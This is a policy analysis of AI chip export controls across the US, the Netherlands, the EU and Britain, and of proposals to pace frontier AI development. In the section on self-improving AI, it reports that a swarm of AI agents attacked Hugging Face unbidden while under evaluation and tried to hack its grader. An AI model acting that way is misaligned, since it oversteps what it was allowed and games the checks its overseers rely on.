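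Megaspeed is alleged to have evaded American controls to route large quantities of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Moving the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a separate allegation that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips. Before November 2026, renting them out from Singapore or Malaysia would generally have been legal, so long as the company had obtained them lawfully.

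That condition makes ownership important. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever it operates. Culper Research reported in May 2026 that an employee had described Megaspeed's former chief executive as still the boss, although the records showed she had given up her shares. Culper is a short seller, which profits when share prices fall, so it had a reason to publicise bad news. Even if she does still run Megaspeed, that would not establish where its parent is based.

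Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press that its business was lawful and that media claims about it were "not supported by verifiable evidence". It also said it had cooperated with BIS inspections, and it hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. The authorities suspected the former chief executive of giving inaccurate information about her role, but concluded that they had too little evidence of a crime.

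As in the Gulf, inspections could help with the first allegation but would help little with the second, because they cannot show who is using the chips remotely. The Associated Press names no military user among the alleged customers. Based on the public evidence, the affair is about Chinese companies' access to compute, and any benefit to the PLA remains an inference.

The policy did not originate with the Megaspeed scandal. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already reported that the government might share a draft with industry as soon as September. The scandal may have affected the timing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics. On 15 November, the day before the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly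 questioned whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" with export restrictions.

### Why these five countries?

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the risk of diversion in these countries as higher than normal and "unacceptable". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

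Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists three objections to the rule: the choice of countries, BIS's capacity to enforce it, and the cost of complying with it.

Trade statistics offer some support for including Malaysia and Indonesia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research company SemiAnalysis, found that China reports importing 75 times more server equipment from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Units linked to Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which fits AI servers much better than ordinary servers, which need no licence but could also cause such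 a gap.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate was 140,000 for 2024 alone. The estimates differ widely even after allowing for later growth and the different periods they cover, and SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data that it sells to subscribers. I would therefore treat a million as a possible order of magnitude rather than a count.

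They also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of the chips reaching China. If so, licences for five foreign countries will not cover the largest route. The trade figures cover Southeast Asia, so they don't support including Brazil.

The security argument for exempting American companies is that Washington can fine or prosecute them more easily than a small operator in Johor. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals in all five countries, which fits the aim of keeping a technology lead.

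### Cost and enforcement

SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Some of that business will return, since operators can look for other tenants while chips are scarce. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had its manufacturers stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, that banks paused related loans, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Much of the loss therefore falls on foreign operators and lenders. The 2018 Act requires officials to consider the effect on the American economy, so a cost estimate made under it could leave out most of these foreign losses.

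Operators also have to trace each customer's ultimate parent and work out which of their sites count as linked. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals involving Chinese remote users. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if BIS now treats those deals as violations.

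Enforcement depends heavily on the operators, because BIS has few officers in the region and cannot see who is logged in to a server in Johor. Rentals leave contracts, payments and usage records, so an investigator who obtains them has more to work with than one looking for a smuggled chip. But an operator that wants to hide a customer can still accept an intermediary's claim about who owns it.

The rule's effect on military risk also depends on what Chinese companies do instead. SemiAnalysis expects that they may train models at home and run them overseas. Because Chinese chips are scarce, this would probably leave them with less compute for training, which serves the aim of keeping a technology lead. The effect on the aim of limiting military use is less clear, because suppliers that Washington can influence would no longer see work that moves from a Malaysian data centre to a Chinese one.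 China may also retaliate. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports a 17 November warning from China's Commerce Ministry.

### Bills on remote access and chip location

The rule leaves a gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The chips don't have to be exported, so an export control does not cover them. American authorities can supervise such a site more easily than one in Malaysia, which gives some protection against military use, but either site would help a Chinese AI company equally.

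The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would amend the 2018 Act to give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled items. BIS could then regulate renting directly, rather than through the supply of chips to data centres, and would be on firmer legal ground if an operator sued. The bill would not provide an estimate of who uses rented compute for what. In early December, SemiAnalysis still counted it among forthcoming legislation.

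The Chip Security Act would address the movement of chips by requiring advanced ones to have a means of verifying their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre-optic cable, so if the server receives a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in mainland China. A slow reply would prove less, because network congestion can delay it.

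Representative Bill Foster has said Nvidia privately told him it could implement such tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). Location checks would give BIS a much better estimate of diversion than smuggling reports and trade statistics. They would not detect a Chinese customer renting a chip that had never left Malaysia, so the two bills address different parts of the problem.

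### The June 2026 order on two AI models

Five months before the rule on renting, the government used export controls directly against AI models. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of what it calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. Officials attributed the harm to the models' capabilities, regardless of which chips had trained them.

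A harm of that kind is easier to test. Evaluators can give a model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and compare its results with those of models that anyone can already download. This comparison covers both the ability gained and foreign availability, which are among the hardest things to estimate for a chip. But testing has to wait until a model exists, and withdrawing an American model does not stop a Chinese company from training its own.

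Controls on compute act earlier, but officials then have to guess what a customer will build. The November rule moved further toward compute controls in one respect, by deleting the control-list entry for model weights when it repealed the Diffusion Rule. The list therefore no longer has a separate category for the weights a customer keeps when a rental ends.

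## How the Netherlands, the European Union and Britain assess the risk

How much China gains from an American chip depends partly on how many chips it can make itself. Its factories rely heavily on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the American controls of October 2022 could have held back China's chip industry for a decade, but with Dutch and Japanese equipment the industry might have recovered within a couple of years. Washington therefore needed the Dutch government to reach a similar judgement about the risk.

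### Three Dutch aims

The foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described the Dutch approach in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). The cabinet had adopted a special framework for chip technology in December 2020, with three aims:

- keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable end uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction
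- avoiding undesirable strategic dependence
- preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards

The first and third resemble the American aims concerning military use and the technology lead. The second concerns Europe's supplies more than China's abilities. Schreinemacher did not define it, but it presumably covers the risk that European manufacturers will come to depend on Chinese factories for chips.

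Officials weigh each application against all three aims, considering the product, its possible uses, the end user and the destination. The aims can conflict, and the framework does not rank them. An official could cite Dutch leadership as a reason to allow or refuse a sale to a Chinese memory-chip maker, because refusing would cost ASML money that it could spend on research, while allowing the sale may help Chinese engineers catch up.

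### Which machines need a licence

In March 2023 Schreinemacher announced controls on the most advanced "immersion" machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Her second letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), calls the choice of equipment "surgical". ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, already needed a licence, and the company has never shipped any of them to China.

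The official gazette published the new rule as the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). For DUV machines it set two thresholds. One is the smallest feature a machine can print, which the rule calculates as

0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the silicon, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. With 193-nanometre light, the result is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, which is below the limit of 45. A machine without water has an aperture of at most about 0.93, which gives a result of at least about 52 nanometres, so it needs no licence.

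The other threshold is for overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. The rule covers machines with an error of 1.50 nanometres or less. Chipmakers can print details finer than 36 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times, but only if the exposures line up closely.

Both thresholds measure how well a machine can make advanced chips, whatever the chips are for. In the explanatory note, the government wrote that such chips can make a "crucial" contribution to advanced military applications and weapons of mass destruction. It also mentioned other significant long-term effects on Dutch and allied security, without describing them. Like BIS, it estimated the paperwork, expecting 24 applications at first and then 20 a year, costing companies between €20,000 and €54,000 annually. It gave no figure for lost sales or for any military effect.

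It is harder for officials to judge the end user of a lithography machine than the end user of a chip. The machine's user is a factory, which may sell chips to hundreds of companies for many years. Officials can find out whether the factory belongs to the army, but they can hardly know who will buy its chips in 2035.

The rule lets the Dutch government withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy. At the start of 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for two DUV models, affecting a few Chinese customers. That September, the Netherlands extended its controls to two older immersion models over which the US government had already claimed authority. ASML then had to apply for licences for these models from the Dutch government instead of the US government. The change tightened Dutch policy and returned the licensing decision to Dutch officials.

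In January 2025 the government extended the rule to equipment for other steps in chipmaking. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025), which announced the change, attributes it to increased security risks, because buyers could combine this equipment with foreign technology to make advanced chips. The ministry amended the rule again that November.

### What the licensing record leaves out

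The Dutch foreign ministry told the television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan in the five years to October 2025. These covered all kinds of dual-use goods. The ministry would not say how many applications it had refused, so outsiders cannot calculate even a crude refusal rate.

Its answers also revealed a gap in the rules that serve the first Dutch aim. EU law requires exporters to report goods that are not on a control list if they know the goods are for military use in a country under an arms embargo. But the EU's embargo on China is only a political declaration from 1989, which does not meet the legal definition of an arms embargo. A Dutch company that knowingly sells an unlisted part to a Chinese weapons maker therefore has no duty to report it, unless the part may be used for weapons of mass destruction or the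 missiles that carry them. The ministry said that companies often report such sales anyway.

The programme later found that ASML had supplied a component to an institute of CETC, a state-owned Chinese military electronics group, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*. ASML also delivered a DUV machine to a quantum research institute in Shenzhen in February 2024. If the component was not on a control list, ASML probably needed no permission to sell it. The ministry defends leaving parts that are easy to buy elsewhere off the list, arguing that controlling them would achieve nothing. The argument is sound, but the ministry did not publish evidence that particular parts are easy to buy elsewhere.

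### Dutch intelligence and American pressure

Officials assessing a licence use reports from the two Dutch intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. In April 2026 the MIVD reported that China was prioritising AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as military "trump cards", and that it was using knowledge gained in the West to modernise its forces. The AIVD has long called China the largest threat to Dutch economic security and said the threat deepened in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. In these assessments, the services judge China's intentions and methods but do not estimate how much another lithography machine would add to its forces.

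It is hard to establish how much American pressure influenced Dutch decisions. 24 News HD's *Dutch to curb chip tech exports for security reasons* (2023) reports that the March 2023 announcement followed such pressure. Schreinemacher wrote only that talks with international partners had also shown the measures to be necessary. The framework is almost two years older than the October 2022 controls, so the Dutch did not simply copy their aims from those rules. But it existed for more than two years before the government used it to justify new controls on DUV machines, which suggests that Washington affected the timing. When members of parliament asked what risks the Netherlands would have run without a reported deal on chip exports, the government referred them to its earlier letter and a confidential briefing (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

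The same difficulty arose in June 2026, when Bloomberg reported that American officials were worried China might have EUV technology. The current trade minister, Sjoerdsma, wrote to parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) that there was no reason for enforcement action at that time, and that Dutch authorities would decide based on objective facts and their own assessment of the risk. He would not say whether Washington had supplied any evidence.

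By then the two governments openly disagreed over the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment comparable to American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their equipment, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The bill calls for countrywide controls on China and several other states, with a presumption of denial that would also apply to servicing machines already sold.

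The Dutch objection concerns both sovereignty and how to assess risk. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a record of written questions and answers, Sjoerdsma describes Dutch policy as country-neutral and aimed at preventing undesirable end use, with each application judged on its merits. A presumption of denial for all of China would make most of that case-by-case judgement unnecessary. Sjoerdsma does share the general American concern about uncontrolled exports. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June he signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, while lobbying in Washington against the bill.

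The servicing ban would probably have the greatest effect. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would hardly affect them at first. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start to produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. ASML's finance chief warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%, or €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion at the 2025 level.

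A ban like this would hold back Chinese chipmaking generally, which serves the aim of keeping a technology lead. Its military value is less certain, since Beijing could reserve the remaining good chips for the armed forces. The Dutch government also fears that the ban would speed up China's development of its own chipmaking equipment. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). In late November his priority was to keep the bill out of the annual US defence legislation.

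### The European Union's technology assessments

EU law sets the framework for dual-use controls, but member states grant the licences. The European Commission's main contribution to assessing the risk has been to ask which technologies Europe should worry about. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) listed ten areas and selected four for assessment with member states: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. The Commission used three criteria:

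- how far the technology could transform performance across many sectors
- the risk of civil and military fusion, meaning that the technology is relevant to both sectors and could advance both
- the risk that somebody could use it to violate human rights

BIS had cited China's policy of military-civil fusion to justify its countrywide ban. The Commission's criterion treats fusion as a property of the technology, whichever country obtains it, so AI would meet the criterion even if China had no such policy. Officials can therefore use it to identify sensitive technologies, but not to judge whether a particular buyer is dangerous.

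The recommendation covered only technology leakage. The Commission's economic security strategy treats supply chains and economic coercion as separate risks, but Dutch officials have to weigh dependence and military use in the same licensing decision.

The Commission also sensibly committed itself to assessing the risks first. Only the outcome of the collective assessments could serve as a basis for discussing new measures, according to a summary by the Flemish agency VLAIO. The law firm Wiggin says the Commission wanted the assessments done by the end of 2023. Washington, by contrast, relaxed its computer controls in 1996 and studied the nuclear consequences two years later.

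The Commission does not appear to have published the results. Confidentiality was one of the guiding principles, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* notes, and a detailed list of Europe's weak points would help an adversary. But the Commission could have released a short summary of how serious it found each risk, as intelligence agencies often do.

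In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, with a full report due in June 2026. In September 2025 it added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the EU's common export control list. Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher had warned in 2023 that Russia could block such additions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on dual-use controls by consensus. The EU avoided that veto by adding the items to its own list. Outsiders cannot check whether the additions match what the risk assessments found.

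### Britain's three-part test

Britain has published the clearest method of the three, though for company takeovers and not for exports. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can review an acquisition and block it, attach conditions or order the buyer to sell. The Act requires the government to publish a statement on how it uses the power to call in deals for review. The statement divides the risk into three parts:

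- target risk: whether somebody could use the company or asset in a way that threatens national security
- acquirer risk: whether the buyer's characteristics, such as its past behaviour or its ties to a hostile state, make its control of the target dangerous
- control risk: how much control the buyer gains, since more control may increase the danger

Ministers generally expect to find all three before they call in a deal, but they can act on fewer. State ownership alone does not count against a buyer.

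Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales, was an early test. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch-based company with a Chinese parent, Wingtech, raised its stake in the factory from 14% to 100%. In November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory.

The published notice gave two reasons, both mainly about the acquired factory. The first was that the factory might resume work on compound semiconductors, which could undermine British capabilities. These chips are made from materials other than plain silicon and have uses in radar and communications. The second was that the factory's location could give the owner access to expertise in the surrounding cluster of chip companies, and its links with those companies might keep the cluster out of future national-security projects. Neither reason concerned the factory's existing products, which were mostly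 older types of chip for cars and other equipment.

On control, the order allowed Nexperia to keep the 14% it had held before, so the government evidently considered a small stake acceptable and full ownership unacceptable. The public explanation is weaker on the acquirer, because neither of the two reasons identifies what made Nexperia a dangerous owner. Its Chinese parent is the obvious answer, but readers have to infer this, and they cannot tell whether officials had evidence about the company or relied on its nationality.

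Nexperia objected that it had offered far-reaching remedies. The American company Vishay bought the factory in March 2024 for $177 million. In November 2024 the government also used the Act to order the Chinese-backed owner of FTDI, a Glasgow chip designer, to sell its 80.2% stake. A revised statement, issued in May 2024, kept the three parts. In July 2025 the government proposed making semiconductors a separate sector on the list of those in which buyers must notify it of a deal.

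### What each government separates

| | Netherlands | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Exports of chipmaking machines | Leakage of whole technologies | Takeovers of companies and assets |
| What is separated | Undesirable end use, dependence, leadership | Transformative effect, civil-military fusion, human rights | Target, acquirer, control |
| Who decides | Foreign trade minister | Commission and member states assess, member states license | A minister in the Cabinet Office |
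| What the public sees | Rules and granted licences, but no refusals | Criteria, but apparently no results | A short notice of each final order, but not the evidence |

The Dutch framework distinguishes between reasons for refusing a sale, while the British test distinguishes between facts that make a deal dangerous. A government could use both, because neither replaces the other. It could use the British test to establish who the buyer is, including any military ties, and the Dutch framework to decide whether it aims to keep a weapon from a foreign army or to keep a foreign industry behind.

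Britain's three-part division of risk would fit chip exports quite well, with the chip as the target, the customer as the acquirer and the quantity of computing power in place of the degree of control. BIS's countrywide rule of 2022 largely removed the customer from this assessment, and the November 2026 rule on renting depends on little about the customer beyond nationality. A published notice with a sentence on each of the three parts would at least let Congress or a court see which parts a licensing decision depended on.

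## Slowing AI progress as a reason to restrict chips

None of the American, Dutch, European or British rules on chips has slowing AI as its stated aim. In autumn 2026, however, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for a slowdown and strict chip controls in the same plan. He published one essay in September and a sequel on 30 November. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law to limit how fast AI companies can use their own models to build better ones. Amodei also wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

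Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis from a research firm that studies China, explains how the slowdown and the controls fit together. The argument has four steps:

1. AI that builds its own successors may be near, and it would be dangerous.
2. American laboratories should therefore slow down.
3. The United States can afford this only if China slows down too.
4. Restricting chips will slow China down.

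In Rhodium's reconstruction of their case, Anthropic and many supporters of tough controls link a slowdown at home to chip controls abroad. Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so the argument combines two aims, slowing AI and keeping a technology lead. It does not depend on what China's armed forces would do with the chips.

### Is self-improving AI near and dangerous?

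AI researchers call the use of AI to build better AI "recursive self-improvement". Laboratories have done this in a mild form for years, using models to write code and make their chips run more efficiently. In the full form, each model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds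 of billions of dollars in damage.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects this view. *黄仁勋发声*, a Chinese report by 龙 on a September conference, says he described recursive self-improvement as reasonable engineering ideas, such as letting a model learn from accumulated experience, and said some people had turned the term into a weapon. He argued that companies could use such methods internally because they must still test a product before releasing it. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that he called predictions of human extinction irresponsible and unscientific.

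Testing before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents carried it out while OpenAI was evaluating them. A model that builds its successor would also do so inside a laboratory, before any customer saw it. Huang's argument about the forecasts is stronger. An incident that did little damage shows that agents can behave badly in a group, but it is weak evidence of how much damage a stronger group would do.

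Huang also agrees with Amodei more than their public quarrel suggests. He said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, though a few weeks later he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In another interview, he said that laboratories unable to control their models should not release them, and he supported outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

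The best independent evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic allowed METR to share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the assessment, Anthropic wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

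People with good access think the danger is serious, but outsiders cannot check most of what those people saw, much as with secret intelligence on the PLA. In this case, the company that holds the evidence is also asking for the policy.

### Should American laboratories slow down?

Time gained by a slowdown is valuable only if somebody uses it well. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Chip controls can help only with the third. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal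 capacity.)

In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports that Sacks, who advised the White House on AI until earlier in 2026, has objected that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. He is partly right, since Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, and Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and Amodei points out that some joint limits would be legally difficult without government support.

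Sacks also criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. He said it could burden smaller developers and was about a hundred times below the level associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A threshold nearer that level would spare small developers, but dangerous models would start to fall below it as better methods reduced the compute needed to build them.

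Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argues instead that America should go faster, and that speed, security and safety become a single strategy once AI starts building AI. This makes sense if the main danger is that China will use powerful AI against the United States. But building it first offers no protection if the main danger is that people will lose control of the AI, and rushing leaves less time to prepare.

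Amodei's commercial position invites suspicion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to let somebody else set the limits, but it does not reduce the danger.

There is also little agreement on what a slowdown would involve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a pause from "pacing", which means choosing a speed and adjusting it, but complains that no one knows how to put pacing into practice. Until its supporters settle on a method, nobody can work out how long it would delay AI progress or how much China would have to slow down to match it.

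### How far China would have to slow down

In June, Sacks estimated that the United States led China in AI by six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) similarly suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These figures can help test the claim that it would be too risky for the United States to slow down alone.

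Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The table subtracts the resulting delays from Sacks's estimate of the lead, assuming China does not slow down.

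| American slowdown | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | 5.5 to 8.5 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 4 to 7 months |
| An extra year, as Amodei hopes | 12 months | none (3 to 6 months behind) |
| Two extra years | 24 months | none (15 to 18 months behind) |

The waiting-period delays are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. Still, the United States could apparently adopt the waiting period and stay ahead without any new chip controls. Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* is therefore too harsh on a slowdown this short. To gain a year or two, the United States would need China to slow down as well.

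The subtraction probably overstates the loss. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a slowdown at American laboratories would also slow China. Chinese companies can "distil" an American model by training their own model on its answers, and they may steal methods or whole models. If American models improve more slowly, there is less to copy. The effect is larger the more Chinese laboratories follow American ones rather than make their own discoveries.

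A different objection, from China, is that the plan tries to contain it while asking for its cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepts that a slowdown would eventually require cooperation with China, yet wants restrictions on chips and models to hold China back. This is a real difficulty, because a country has little reason to trust a safety agreement offered by a rival that openly wants a larger lead.

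The two policies are at least partly compatible. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while the chip controls stayed in force, and Amodei praises it for those steps. But China would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, whereas limiting its AI development would be a major concession.

### How many chips China makes for itself

Chip controls can slow China only if its own factories cannot replace the chips it loses. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the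 world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

China would need about fourteen such campuses to match that one American site. This comparison is better evidence of what China can do with Huawei's chips alone than of the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips at home and rent them abroad. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit the most important ways it could expand.

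China's main advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of power generation that could help China narrow the gap. Cheap power lets a company make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that controls make the shortage temporary. He writes that the United States is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers. Huang has made the same argument for years. But Mueller also reports that China launched a $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and has discouraged its companies from buying from Nvidia. Beijing seems determined to make its own chips whatever Washington lets it buy. American policy can still affect how quickly it succeeds, since lost imports give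 Chinese chipmakers more customers, while controls on equipment make it harder to serve them.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium estimated how different American policies would change the compute gap, which it measures as the compute installed in the United States divided by the total compute available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 exports. These measures would widen the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. The 2030 results depend on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

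| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser terms | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the United States has the same compute in both scenarios, strict enforcement leaves China with about 40% less compute in 2027. By 2030, China would have about 40% less if its chip production grows quickly and 70% less if it grows slowly, in which case Chinese companies would also depend more on American chips.

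Suppose Mueller is right and strict enforcement is the only reason that Chinese production takes off. The choice in the table is then between strict enforcement with fast growth and looser terms with slow growth, and the gap in 2030 is 5 times either way. On these figures, strict enforcement would give the United States a larger lead for a few years, but China would enter the 2030s with a much stronger chip industry. That trade-off makes sense if AI will reach its most dangerous stage before 2030, but not if the contest will last longer.

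Rhodium thinks a muddled policy somewhere between the two scenarios is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. It also concludes that the government has to close the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental under either policy. A transactional approach needs this too, because Washington has little to bargain with if Chinese companies can get the same chips without its permission.

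The gap could widen even if China's progress did not slow in absolute terms. Suppose, for illustration, that American compute grows tenfold between 2027 and 2030. Under strict enforcement with slow Chinese growth, the gap widens from 12 to 17 times, but China's compute still grows about sevenfold (10 × 12 ÷ 17). That result would please an official who wanted a lead, but one who wanted to stop anyone from building a dangerous model would care whether China had enough compute to build it, which the ratio does not measure.

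### Why a compute gap is not yet a military gap

Rhodium's ratio covers all the compute available to Chinese firms, most of which serves shops, social networks and commercial laboratories. The PLA could have plenty of compute even if China had far less than the United States. If the United States had the equivalent of 20 million H100s (a hypothetical figure), a 17-fold gap would still leave China with about 1.2 million. The hypothetical laboratory that wanted to find warships in satellite images ordered 400, or about 0.03% of that. A government that gave its armed forces priority access to chips could meet many such needs.

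Military strength depends on many things besides AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in the best AI models becomes military domination, and why people treat models as decisive while ignoring manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. Comparing how much compute countries have cannot answer these questions.

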